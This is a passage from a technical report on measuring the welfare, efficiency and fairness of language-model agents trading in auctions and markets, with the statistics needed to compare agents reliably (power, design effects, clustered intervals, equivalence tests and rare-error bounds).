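For example, four traders who should each earn 20 might earn 35, 35, 5 and 5. The total is still 80, so efficiency is 100%, but profit dispersion is 15. The random traders did worse than people on this measure. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder recommended profit dispersion over efficiency as a marker of traders' intelligence.

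An evaluator can run constrained random traders through the same program as the language models, with the same values and the same number of chances to trade. If the models reach 97% efficiency and the random traders reach 96%, the models' skill has added almost nothing to welfare.

### How low regret protects welfare

Individual play and welfare are more closely connected in a first-price auction. If the bidders have little regret, meaning they would have gained little by following a fixed alternative rule, welfare cannot be very low. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a short proof for equilibrium play, and the same steps work for low-regret play.

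We can compare each bidder's actual profit with what it would have earned by always bidding half its value while the others' bids stayed the same.

1. In each round, the bidder with the highest value would have earned at least $\tfrac12v_t^*-p_t$. If its new bid wins, it earns $\tfrac12v_t^*$. If its new bid loses, some rival bid at least $\tfrac12v_t^*$, so $\tfrac12v_t^*-p_t$ is zero or negative, and the bidder earns zero.
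2. The other bidders would have earned at least zero, since a bid of half one's value never loses money.
3. Let $R$ be the bidders' total regret. Their actual profits fall short of these alternatives by at most $R$, so together they earned at least $\sum_t(\tfrac12v_t^*-p_t)-R$.
4. The seller received $\sum_tp_t$. Adding this to the bidders' profits gives total welfare, and the prices cancel:

$$\sum_tW_t\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_tv_t^*-R.$$

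The proof assumes nothing about how values arise or whether play has converged. It also uses only one alternative, which the evaluator can fix before seeing any data, so the regret estimate avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the best alternative in hindsight.

Randomizing the alternative bid improves the bound from one half to $1-1/e$, or about 63%. Instead of bidding half its value $v$, the bidder draws a bid $b$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$ with probability density $1/(v-b)$. A winning bid of $b$ earns $v-b$, which cancels the density, so the expected profit against a highest rival bid of $p$ in that range is $(1-1/e)v-p$. The other steps stay the same.

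In the three-bidder example, the best possible welfare averages 75. With no regret, the first bound guarantees 37.5 and the sharper one 47.4. If each bidder has an average regret of 2 per round, both guarantees fall by 6. Random allocation gives an average of 50, which is more than even the sharper bound guarantees. The sharper bound is more useful when bidders' values differ so much that random allocation would do badly, as when one of ten bidders values the item at 100 and the rest at nearly zero.

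Low regret does not guarantee high welfare in a second-price auction if bidders can bid above their value. Suppose one bidder values the item at 90 but always bids 0, while another values it at 10 and always bids 100. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, so it has no regret. The first would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no regret either. Welfare is 10 out of a possible 90. In a first-price auction, the second bidder would pay its own bid of 100 and have high regret.

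The price of anarchy is the worst ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare. For first-price auctions it is at least $1-1/e$. Trivedi and colleagues cite a proof by Jin and Lu that it is exactly $1-1/e^2$, about 86.5%, when bidders' values are independent. Actual welfare losses can be much smaller than these bounds imply.

In the previous section's auction, a strong bidder has a value of up to 100 and a weak one has a value of up to 50. In the first-price equilibrium, a weak bidder with a value of 50 beats a strong bidder with a value of 90, who bids only 31.6. Efficiency averaged over all values is still 98.1%, compared with 100% in a second-price auction. An evaluator who gives agents different value ranges in a first-price auction should therefore compare their efficiency with the equilibrium figure, since rational bidders would also fall short of 100%.

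A reserve price has a similar effect. In the earlier second-price example with a reserve of 50, average welfare falls from 75 to 70.3 because the item sometimes goes unsold, so rational bidders reach only 94% efficiency.

### Agents that bid for prompts

The Google DeepMind and Google Research paper discussed at the start of this report gives a stronger welfare guarantee for markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The guarantee is based on the idea that competition between the strongest bidders limits how much welfare a first-price auction can lose.

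Suppose at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the average highest value. Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor. In equilibrium, competition between these bidders keeps the winning bid, and therefore welfare, at or above the floor. The usual argument then guarantees a share of $1-1/e$ of the welfare that lies above the floor. Together, the guaranteed share is

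$$\alpha+\left(1-\frac1e\right)(1-\alpha)=\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%.

Real competition is less reliable, since only one model may be good at an unusual prompt. Bidders who know this can shade their bids more, so the general version of the bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the chance $\epsilon$ that fewer than $m$ bidders clear the floor. Suppose the floor is 90% of the average highest value, and at least $m$ bidders clear it on 90% of prompts. With $m = 2$, the penalty cancels the improvement and the guarantee stays at 63%. The guarantee is 74% with $m = 4$ and 84% with $m = 16$.

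To see how much welfare such a market might lose in practice, the researchers simulated one with EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers from 112 language models. They left out two models of unknown size. The other 110 were the bidders, and each valued a prompt at its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its number of parameters. A bidder knew its own value and which of 20 groups the prompt belonged to, but only the distribution of its rivals' values. The last two columns of the table show the results on the ordinary and rescaled measures.

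| How the market assigns prompts | Efficiency | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 0% |
| Always to the best single model | 78.1% | 52% |
| To the best model for each group of prompts | 89.4% | 77% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 98% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 97% |

In the adversarial version, each bidder chose the bid that reduced welfare most while giving up at most 5% of its best available profit. Welfare still fell only slightly. The auction beat a rule that assigns each group of prompts to its best model, because a specialist can outbid that model on the prompts where that model is weak. The competitive-floor bound for this market was 79.9%, well above 63% but still far below the simulated result.

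Smaller markets lost more welfare when one bidder dominated. The comparison used several groups of four models with almost the same best possible welfare. When the four were similar general-purpose models, the second-highest value was 7.7% below the highest on average, and the adversarial equilibrium lost 0.4% of welfare. With one strong general model and three weak specialised ones, the gap was 35.6% and the loss was 5.1%. Replacing one of the weak models with a second general model cut the loss to 0.8%.

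A platform could create the same competition by entering its own model and bidding that model's announced value on every prompt. This bid would act as a reserve price. The platform could also remove weak models before bidding starts, but this might remove the best model for some prompts.

The simulation is good evidence that the rules of a first-price auction would reduce welfare only slightly in such a market if bidders played close to equilibrium. It doesn't show whether language models would play that way, because an algorithm computed the bids. The models in the dataset supplied only the scores from which the researchers estimated values. A similar test with language models prompted to bid would need to use the same values, so that any extra welfare loss could be attributed to the bidding.

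### When agents know more and trade less

In two-sided trade, rational players can lose a larger share of the possible gains. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 makes one offer to a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller's best price is 50, which the buyer accepts half the time. The average gain is 37.5 out of a possible 50, so efficiency is 75% even though neither player has made a mistake.

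The problem is harder when one side's information affects what the item is worth to the other, as in used-car markets. A price can then reveal what the seller knows, and the buyer has to worry about being offered a bad car. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) proves that equilibrium play still achieves a constant fraction of the possible gains, but only under added conditions. The bounds depend heavily on rare cases in which the seller's information is unusually pessimistic or the buyer's is unusually optimistic.

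*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving agents more information helps, using ten models, including several of the latest. In its double auction, three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model, each submit one sealed price. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

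Under the coarse condition, each agent received its own value or cost and the ranking of the others'. Under full disclosure, each agent received every agent's exact value or cost. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that some of the models achieved over 30 markets.

| Model | Order only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
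| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Gains were lost because buyers bid too little and sellers asked too much, not because the wrong traders were paired. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs formed by the submitted prices could have produced over 99% of the maximum gains under full disclosure, but many of these pairs failed to trade. Sellers in every model asked further above their cost than in the coarse condition, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their value.

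For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 80, the seller's cost is 40, and both know these figures. The buyer might bid 55 and the seller might ask for 65. Both could have profited at a price of 60, but the auction ends without a trade. Erdogan and colleagues found that full disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a wide margin. In markets with narrow margins, several models completed more trades under full disclosure. The researchers weighted each auction by its maximum possible gains, so the markets with the largest possible gains had the most influence on the percentages in the table.

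These losses do not prove that the agents were irrational. With exact information, a single buyer and seller who each submit one price have many equilibria. In one, both name 60. In another, the buyer bids 40 and the seller asks 80. The buyer could then trade only by paying at least its full value, and the seller only by accepting its cost or less, so neither can gain by changing its price alone. Welfare is zero because the traders have failed to coordinate. To find out whether they have also made mistakes, an evaluator would have to compare each price with the best reply to the prices the other traders actually submit, averaged over repeated runs.

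These percentages also use a different scale from the rescaled measure, because zero means that nobody trades. Random traders who never accept a loss would score above zero.

Knowing the other agent's exact values sometimes improved outcomes. When two agents exchanged quantities of two goods, learning the other's exact values instead of its order of preference raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1% to 85.6%, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten goods, which allowed many more possible exchanges, exact values helped nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's share nearly unchanged. A mediator that received exact values and proposed exchanges to maximise the total gain also achieved nearly the best possible outcome.

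The researchers separate these effects by scoring both the best offer made during a negotiation and the final deal. If both are poor, the agents failed to find a good trade. If one agent made an excellent offer but the final deal was worse, the loss came from bargaining over shares. The confidence intervals account for variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market, so small differences between models are less reliable than the large drops in the auction.

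### When agents do not know what their users want

All these studies assign the agents their values, but an agent that trades for a real person has to find out what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Agents running on Claude then traded the books for them. The participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent represented its user.

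The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their users did (a Kendall's tau of 0.22), compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users.

In the three-bidder auction, agents can bid well and still produce poor outcomes if their information is poor. Suppose every agent plays the equilibrium, but half the time its prompt contains a random number from 0 to 100 instead of its user's true value. The agent with the highest number in its prompt always wins, so efficiency is 100% when measured by those numbers. For half of the winners, the number is the user's true value and averages 75, but for the other half, the user's true value averages 50. Average welfare for the users and the seller is therefore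 62.5, which is 83% of the maximum and halfway between the 50 expected from random allocation and the maximum of 75.

An evaluator of such a market should calculate welfare twice, once using the values the agents had and once using the users' own values. The first figure measures how well the agents traded. The gap between the two shows how much a longer interview might increase welfare. In Project Swap, the researchers also reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

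### Who receives the gains

If three bidders in a first-price auction all bid the same fraction of their value, average welfare is 75 whether they bid a tenth, two thirds or all of it. The seller's share of that welfare is 10%, 67% or 100%, respectively. In one-on-one bargaining, the price also doesn't change welfare when the parties reach a profitable deal, because it only divides a fixed gain.

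Erdogan and colleagues therefore also score each bargain for balance. If the seller receives a share $s$ of the gain, the score is $4s(1-s)$, which is 1 for an equal split, 0.36 for a 90–10 split and 0 when one side takes everything. With up to six messages per negotiation, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, which is a clear improvement if only welfare is measured. But the average balance score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is about the score of a 96–4 split.

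Averaging over roles can again hide the imbalance. The next table shows the share of the gain that GPT-5.1 sellers received when players could exchange only one offer and one reply.

| | Knew only that a profitable deal was possible | Knew both the value and the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the offer | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| Buyer makes the offer | 27.4% | 0.4% |
| Average of the two | 48.1% | 48.9% |

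Under full disclosure, whoever made the offer took almost everything, but the average looks like an equal split.

Equilibrium theory predicts these lopsided deals. As in the ultimatum game, the responder should accept any positive gain, so a proposer who knows both figures should demand nearly all of the gain. The same logic applies to the longer negotiations because the player who started also made the last offer. In six-message negotiations under full disclosure, Grok 4.7 sellers received 98.7% of the gain when they started, close to the prediction. Claude Opus 5.5's agreements had an average balance score of 0.92, so they were fairer but much further from equilibrium. Using balance as a measure of rationality would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. Accepting a deal that loses money is a clearer mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such a deal in 8.9% of negotiations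 when it knew nothing about the other side, and never under full disclosure.

In the exchange of two goods, a player who took a larger share could also shrink the total gain. In markets where the second player had more scope to do this, full disclosure with GPT-6 Sol raised that player's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total but lowered the first player's by 22.5%.

People may not notice that their agent has done badly. In December 2025, 69 employees took part in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market in which Claude agents bought and sold their belongings. Two of its four parallel markets used only Opus, a larger Claude model, and two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models negotiated better prices and that the people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out. The price of a completed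 deal affects how the gain is split but not its total, so a measure of welfare would not have shown this loss either. Evaluators can detect it by running the same market again with the two models' roles swapped and reporting each user's gain separately.

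## How many rounds and sessions are enough

Every figure an evaluation reports, whether a deviation, a payoff loss or a share of welfare, is an average over a limited number of auctions. A second run of the same experiment would give a different figure, and an evaluator has to know how much the figure varies between runs before drawing conclusions from a difference between two agents.

### What makes results vary

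Longer sessions average out some kinds of variation and leave others untouched.

| Source of variation | Do more rounds in the same sessions reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Value draws | Yes | Comparing agents on the same draws |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Yes | Several answers to the same prompt |
| Shared history in a session | Hardly | More sessions |
| Opponents | No | More opponents |
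| Prompt wording | No | More wordings |
| Model version | No | Running the test on other versions |

Rounds in the same session share a history, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent loses its first few auctions by bad luck, notes that it should bid higher, and does so for the rest of the session. Running another hundred rounds would give a more precise average for that session but little information about how the agent behaves in other sessions.

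Rewording a prompt can change a result by far more than the reported error suggests. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 13%. Rewording the description raised the rate to about two thirds. The interval was therefore useless as an estimate for the game, although it was fair for the original prompt.

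*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that as test items are added, the reported interval narrows but the error from using one particular prompt or AI judge stays the same size, so the interval contains the right answer less and less often. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

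A study that tests one version of a model has a sample of one version, however many games it plays. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their games over three days in February 2026, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o-mini, so nobody can add more games with that model to their data.

Whether a source of variation counts as noise depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals are wider for the population because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the population. Similarly, an evaluator who cares only about three scripted rivals can treat them as fixed, but one who wants to make a claim about rivals in general has to test against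 a sample of them.

NIST also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. For an auction, the model could split each bid's deviation into an overall average, a session effect, a wording effect and a remainder. These models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Revenue and the luck of the draw

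If everyone bids their value in the three-bidder second-price auction, revenue averages 50, with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{1/20}$, or 22.4. The average of 15 independent auctions has a standard error of $22.4/\sqrt{15}$, or 5.8, so its 95% interval is about ±12. A seller who averaged 58 over 15 auctions could not tell whether the bidders had overbid or had drawn high values.

To compare two conditions, such as two prompts, the evaluator picks the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and should detect a true difference of $\delta$ at least 80% of the time. This second figure is the test's power. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per auction, each condition needs about

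$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

auctions. A rise in revenue of 5, which is what uniform 10% overbidding would cause, takes $2\times7.85\times500/25$, or about 314 auctions per condition. Because $\delta$ is squared, a rise of 2.5 would take four times as many. The same arithmetic explains why *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement on a benchmark and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

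Most of the noise in revenue comes from the value draws. Subtracting equilibrium revenue for the same draws removes that noise, as in the earlier two-round example. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives 16 auctions per condition instead of 314. Adding the average difference to 50, the expected equilibrium revenue, gives an estimate of long-run revenue.

Subtraction helps less when the agents play very differently from the prediction. If all three bid half their values, revenue is always half the predicted figure. Actual revenue and its difference from predicted revenue then both have a standard deviation of 11.2, so subtracting the prediction does not reduce the variation. Fitting a line that relates actual revenue to predicted revenue solves this problem, because the line can have a slope of one half.

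Two agents should also face the same draws, so that the evaluator can compare them auction by auction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports its effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, a typical pair of models has to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. With pairing, the required difference falls to 8 points, and with both pairing and averaging over many answers per problem, it falls to between 2 and 4.

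In a repeated auction, pairing works best in the first round. After that, two agents with the same values have different histories, so they no longer face the same situation.

### Why 225 bids can be worth 23

Bids from the same session resemble each other. The within-session correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variation that lies between sessions. If each session contains $m$ bids, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent bids by a factor of

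$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

which statisticians call the design effect. The 2025 auction study by Shah and colleagues had 225 bids per format in five sessions, or 45 bids per session. The correlation is unknown, but if it were 0.2, the design effect would be 9.8 and the 225 bids would carry as much information as $225/9.8$, or about 23, independent bids. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and changes the design.

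| Sessions | Bids per session | Total bids | Equivalent independent bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 225 | 23 |
| 5 | 450 | 2,250 | 25 |
| 25 | 9 | 225 | 87 |
| 50 | 45 | 2,250 | 230 |

Making the five sessions ten times as long adds only as much information as two independent bids. A session of any length provides at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent bids, which is five here.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real test results. On a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template, the average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The simple formula underestimated the increase by up to 21%, mainly because the benchmark has a limited number of templates.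 Correcting for that limit made the prediction almost exact. An auction evaluator can always run another session, so the simple formula should be adequate without this correction.

Repeating the last step of an experiment, like lengthening a session, adds measurements but no independent runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied 27 independent lineages of an agent that revised its own surrounding program. The smallest gain it could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. Under one plausible assumption, testing every version an unlimited number of times would lower this only to 5.9.

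Laboratories that test people run long sessions partly because recruiting subjects is expensive. A new session with a language model requires no recruiting, and its prompts cost less because they contain no history. Unless the evaluator wants to measure learning, many single-round sessions are a better use of the budget than a few long ones.

### Intervals from a handful of sessions

The safest analysis reduces each session to one number and treats those numbers as the data. Suppose five first-price sessions have average signed deviations of −10, −7, −4, −1 and +2, and the 225 individual deviations have a standard deviation of 10. The overall average is −4, and four methods give four different 95% intervals for it.

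| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all 225 bids as independent | −5.3 to −2.7 |
| Clustered standard error | −7.7 to −0.3 |
| Bootstrap over sessions | −7.6 to −0.4 |
| t-test on the five session averages | −9.9 to +1.9 |

A clustered standard error is based on the sum of the bids' deviations from the overall average within each session. It can be much larger than the ordinary standard error. Miller found that it was about three times as large on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. A bootstrap over sessions draws five sessions at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated averages.

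Both methods are reasonable with many sessions, but their intervals are too narrow with only five. They measure the spread of the sessions around the sample average, which understates the true spread, and they don't account for the uncertainty in that spread. The t-test corrects for both problems by multiplying the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96. Only the t-test's interval includes zero, so the apparent underbidding could be due to chance.

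Qiu tested the bootstrap on 40 programming tasks drawn from eight, four, two or one software repositories, resampling whole repositories. The nominal 95% intervals contained the correct score 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% of the time, respectively. Coverage was 0% with one repository because every resample was identical, so the interval had no width. Intervals based on the between-repository variation in earlier results from other systems contained the correct score 94% to 95% of the time. An evaluator who can run only a few expensive sessions could likewise take $\rho$ from earlier experiments with similar agents.

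Tests that work by rearranging the data have a smallest possible p-value, which depends on the sample size. If a study compares two prompts over five paired sessions and every pair favours the same prompt, a two-sided sign test gives $p=2/2^5$, or 0.0625, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun correlated ratings across the four models with enough valid moves, and with so few models no result could have had a p-value below 0.083. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, had to drop one test because it ran on only four trials.

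### Repeated answers and learning across rounds

Repeated calls add little information when a model returns the same answer every time. If an agent at temperature zero bids 55 in all fifty calls with a value of 60, the evaluator effectively has one observation. The standard error of the bid at that value is zero, which is correct for that exact prompt but badly misleading about the agent in general. Testing new values and new wordings would add much more than further calls with the same prompt.

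Repeated calls help when answers vary, but each extra call helps less. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the chance of a correct answer still differs between questions.

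Lowering the temperature is not a sound way to save calls, because it changes the behaviour under study. In a true-or-false version of the same example, it also triples the variation between questions, because the model is now always right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time.

Agents that carry their own history also settle into habits. *CogArena* reports that they violate the assumption of independent trials more than people do. It could not run 32% of its 1,560 planned tests, mostly because a session ended early or the agent gave identical answers throughout. Grouping trials into blocks to allow for dependence changed 5.5% of the grades but not the benchmark's ranking of models. Dependence could still matter more for estimates of effect size.

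Grouping rounds into blocks cannot distinguish a habit from learning. If an agent underbids by 15 in its first round and by 1 in its fifteenth, an average error of −8 describes neither its early nor its late bidding. Adding fifteen more rounds would change that average rather than measure it more precisely. An evaluator who wants to measure learning should calculate one improvement score per session, such as the average absolute error in the first five rounds minus that in the last five, and then test whether the scores are above zero across sessions.

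### Ten models, five games and 300 seeds

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) measured how many plays it takes to rank models in games. Ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters played each other in five two-player games, and each pairing played every game 300 times. Every play was a single round with its own random seed, so no history carried over.

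The researchers then drew smaller samples from these 300 seeds and checked how often they ranked two models in the same order as the full set. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price, 20 seeds gave the same order for 95% of pairs. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide a budget among several battlefields, reaching 95% took 200 seeds.

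The difference arises because nearly every model divided its budget evenly in Colonel Blotto, so average scores ran only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100, while in Cournot they ran from 7.8 to 48.9. Greater noise was not the cause, since a model's results, relative to its average score, varied far less from seed to seed in Colonel Blotto than in Cournot. The number of plays an evaluator needs depends on the gap between models compared with the noise.

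For a new experiment, 200 seeds are probably too few. A sample of 200 contains two thirds of the full set of 300, so the two would often rank models the same way even if the models were equally good. The same caution applies to *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, which reports that rankings from the first 30 episodes per pairing correlated above 0.95 with rankings from all 50.

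Mammadli and colleagues also calculated which gaps between models were large enough to detect with 80% power. In the games where the method worked, the share of detectable gaps levelled off at about 150 seeds. Some games never reached the required standard, even with 300. Their formula, adapted from Miller's, shows why more seeds eventually stop helping. If models A and B each play $K$ seeds against the same $M$ opponents, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is

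$$\delta=2.80\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{M}}.$$

The two $\sigma$ terms measure how much each model's score varies from seed to seed against one opponent. The $\omega$ term measures how much the gap between A and B varies from one opponent to another, and it is not divided by $K$. The next table assumes $\sigma=30$ for both models and $\omega=10$.

| Seeds per opponent | Detectable gap, 8 opponents | Detectable gap, 16 opponents |
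|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.7 | 9.7 |
| 150 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 9.9 | 7.0 |

Doubling the number of opponents makes the test much more sensitive, but doubling the seeds from 150 to 300 barely helps. An evaluator who cares only about these eight opponents can drop $\omega$, which makes the detectable gap 3.4 with 150 seeds.

These were small models, and stronger ones may be harder to distinguish. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Colonel Blotto, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, so models that play close to equilibrium get nearly the same results. Mammadli and colleagues therefore recommend games that are not zero-sum for tests meant to stay useful as models improve. Scoring models against a deliberately flawed scripted opponent could also distinguish strong ones, because they may differ in how quickly they exploit the flaw.

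### Win rates and the 356-game bound

Rankings based on wins need many games because each game yields so little information. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* works out the number for two models whose ratings differ by 50 points, a gap at which the stronger model should win about 57.2% of games. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed win rate $\hat p$ can stray from the true rate $p$ in $n$ independent games:

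$$P(|\hat p-p|>\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

To tell 57.2% from an even 50%, $\epsilon$ has to be 0.072. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $n=356$ games per pairing.

The benchmark included 10 to 18 games per pairing of models. With 18 games between two equal models, the 95% interval for the win rate is about ±23 percentage points, or roughly ±170 rating points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore make no claims about individual pairings and pool all 28, which gives each model more than 100 games. Even then, the ratings had a typical standard deviation of 40 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±80, so a 50-point gap between two models would usually remain in doubt.

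Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any kind of score between 0 and 1. The normal approximation gives an interval of the same width with about 185 games. But that interval only just separates 57.2% from 50%, so a test with 185 games would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 380 games by a standard power calculation, so the number of games from Hoeffding's inequality is a sensible target.

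Scoring an agent's moves often takes fewer rounds than scoring its outcomes. If the benchmark bid is 40, one auction is enough to show that a bid of 50 is 10 above it, whether or not the bidder wins.

### No significant deviation is not rationality

With too little data, even an irrational agent's bids can show no significant difference from the benchmark, so that result alone doesn't establish that an agent is rational. In the five sessions above, the average deviation of −4 was not significant, but the interval reached down to −9.9, so the data didn't rule out a deviation more than twice as large.

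To support a claim of rational play, the evaluator has to show that the deviation is small. An equivalence test does this by assuming the deviation is large unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, such as ±2, within which a deviation would not matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a deviation below −2 and the other to rule out one above +2. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The table assumes that session averages have a standard deviation of 4.7, as in the example.

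| Sessions | Average deviation | 95% interval | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.0 | −9.9 to +1.9 | −8.5 to +0.5 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 40 | −0.5 | −2.0 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.8 | Not shown | Yes |
| 200 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The agent in the last row almost certainly underbids, but by too little to matter much. If an agent's true average deviation is zero, a test with this margin needs about 50 sessions to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence.

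The margin should depend on how much payoff a mistake loses. In the first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 60 who misses the benchmark bid of 40 by 2 loses about 0.8% of the best available payoff against equilibrium rivals. An evaluator who considers a 1% loss negligible could defend a margin of ±2 at that value. Choosing the margin after seeing the data would let the evaluator pick one that fits the results, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance.

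The average deviation can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The evaluator should therefore apply the same reasoning to payoff loss. This loss cannot be negative, so it needs only an upper limit. If the upper end of the interval for the average loss is below 1%, the agent plays almost as well as possible against those opponents, however much its bids deviate.

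### Many comparisons

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, an average of two or three pairs would differ significantly by chance. Adding formats, prompts and measures multiplies the number of tests, which raises the expected number of false positives.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/45$, the next with $0.05/44$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every pair, not only the pairs a researcher wants to report.

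Correcting for 45 comparisons lowers the significance level from $0.05$ to $0.05/45$, which raises the number of auctions needed to detect a revenue rise of 5 from 314 to about 670 per condition. The power calculation by Mammadli and colleagues uses the $0.05$ level for each of its 45 pairs, so a study that corrects for all of them would need larger samples to detect the same gaps. It is often better to name two or three important comparisons before the experiment and label the rest as exploratory.

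### Rare mistakes that cost a lot

Averages from small samples are least reliable when most bids are good and a few are terrible. The bids in *Engineering Simplicity* had this pattern. Some sealed bids missed the bidder's value by $10 to $20 in an auction where no value exceeded $49.

An agent might play the equilibrium in 99% of first-price auctions but add a stray zero or two in the other 1% and bid 1,000. It would earn 8.3 on average in the normal auctions and lose about 950 in the others, for an average loss of about 1.3 per auction. A test of 100 auctions has a 37% chance of containing no such bid, which would make the agent look flawless.

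If $n$ independent trials contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ for $p$, the error rate that would produce no errors in $n$ trials only 5% of the time. An agent that makes no errors in 100 auctions could therefore still have an error rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free auctions.

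The rule assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster because an agent that misreads the game's rules keeps misreading them all session, each session should count as one trial. Five error-free sessions are then compatible with errors in as many as 45% of sessions.

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when an agent makes no errors in 20 auctions, because it gives an error rate of 0% with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and it recommends Bayesian and other alternatives. An evaluator can also look for rare mistakes by testing situations likely to cause them, such as very low values, ties and unusual number formats. This finds errors faster than random draws do, but it doesn't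 show how often they occur in ordinary play.

### Planning the experiment

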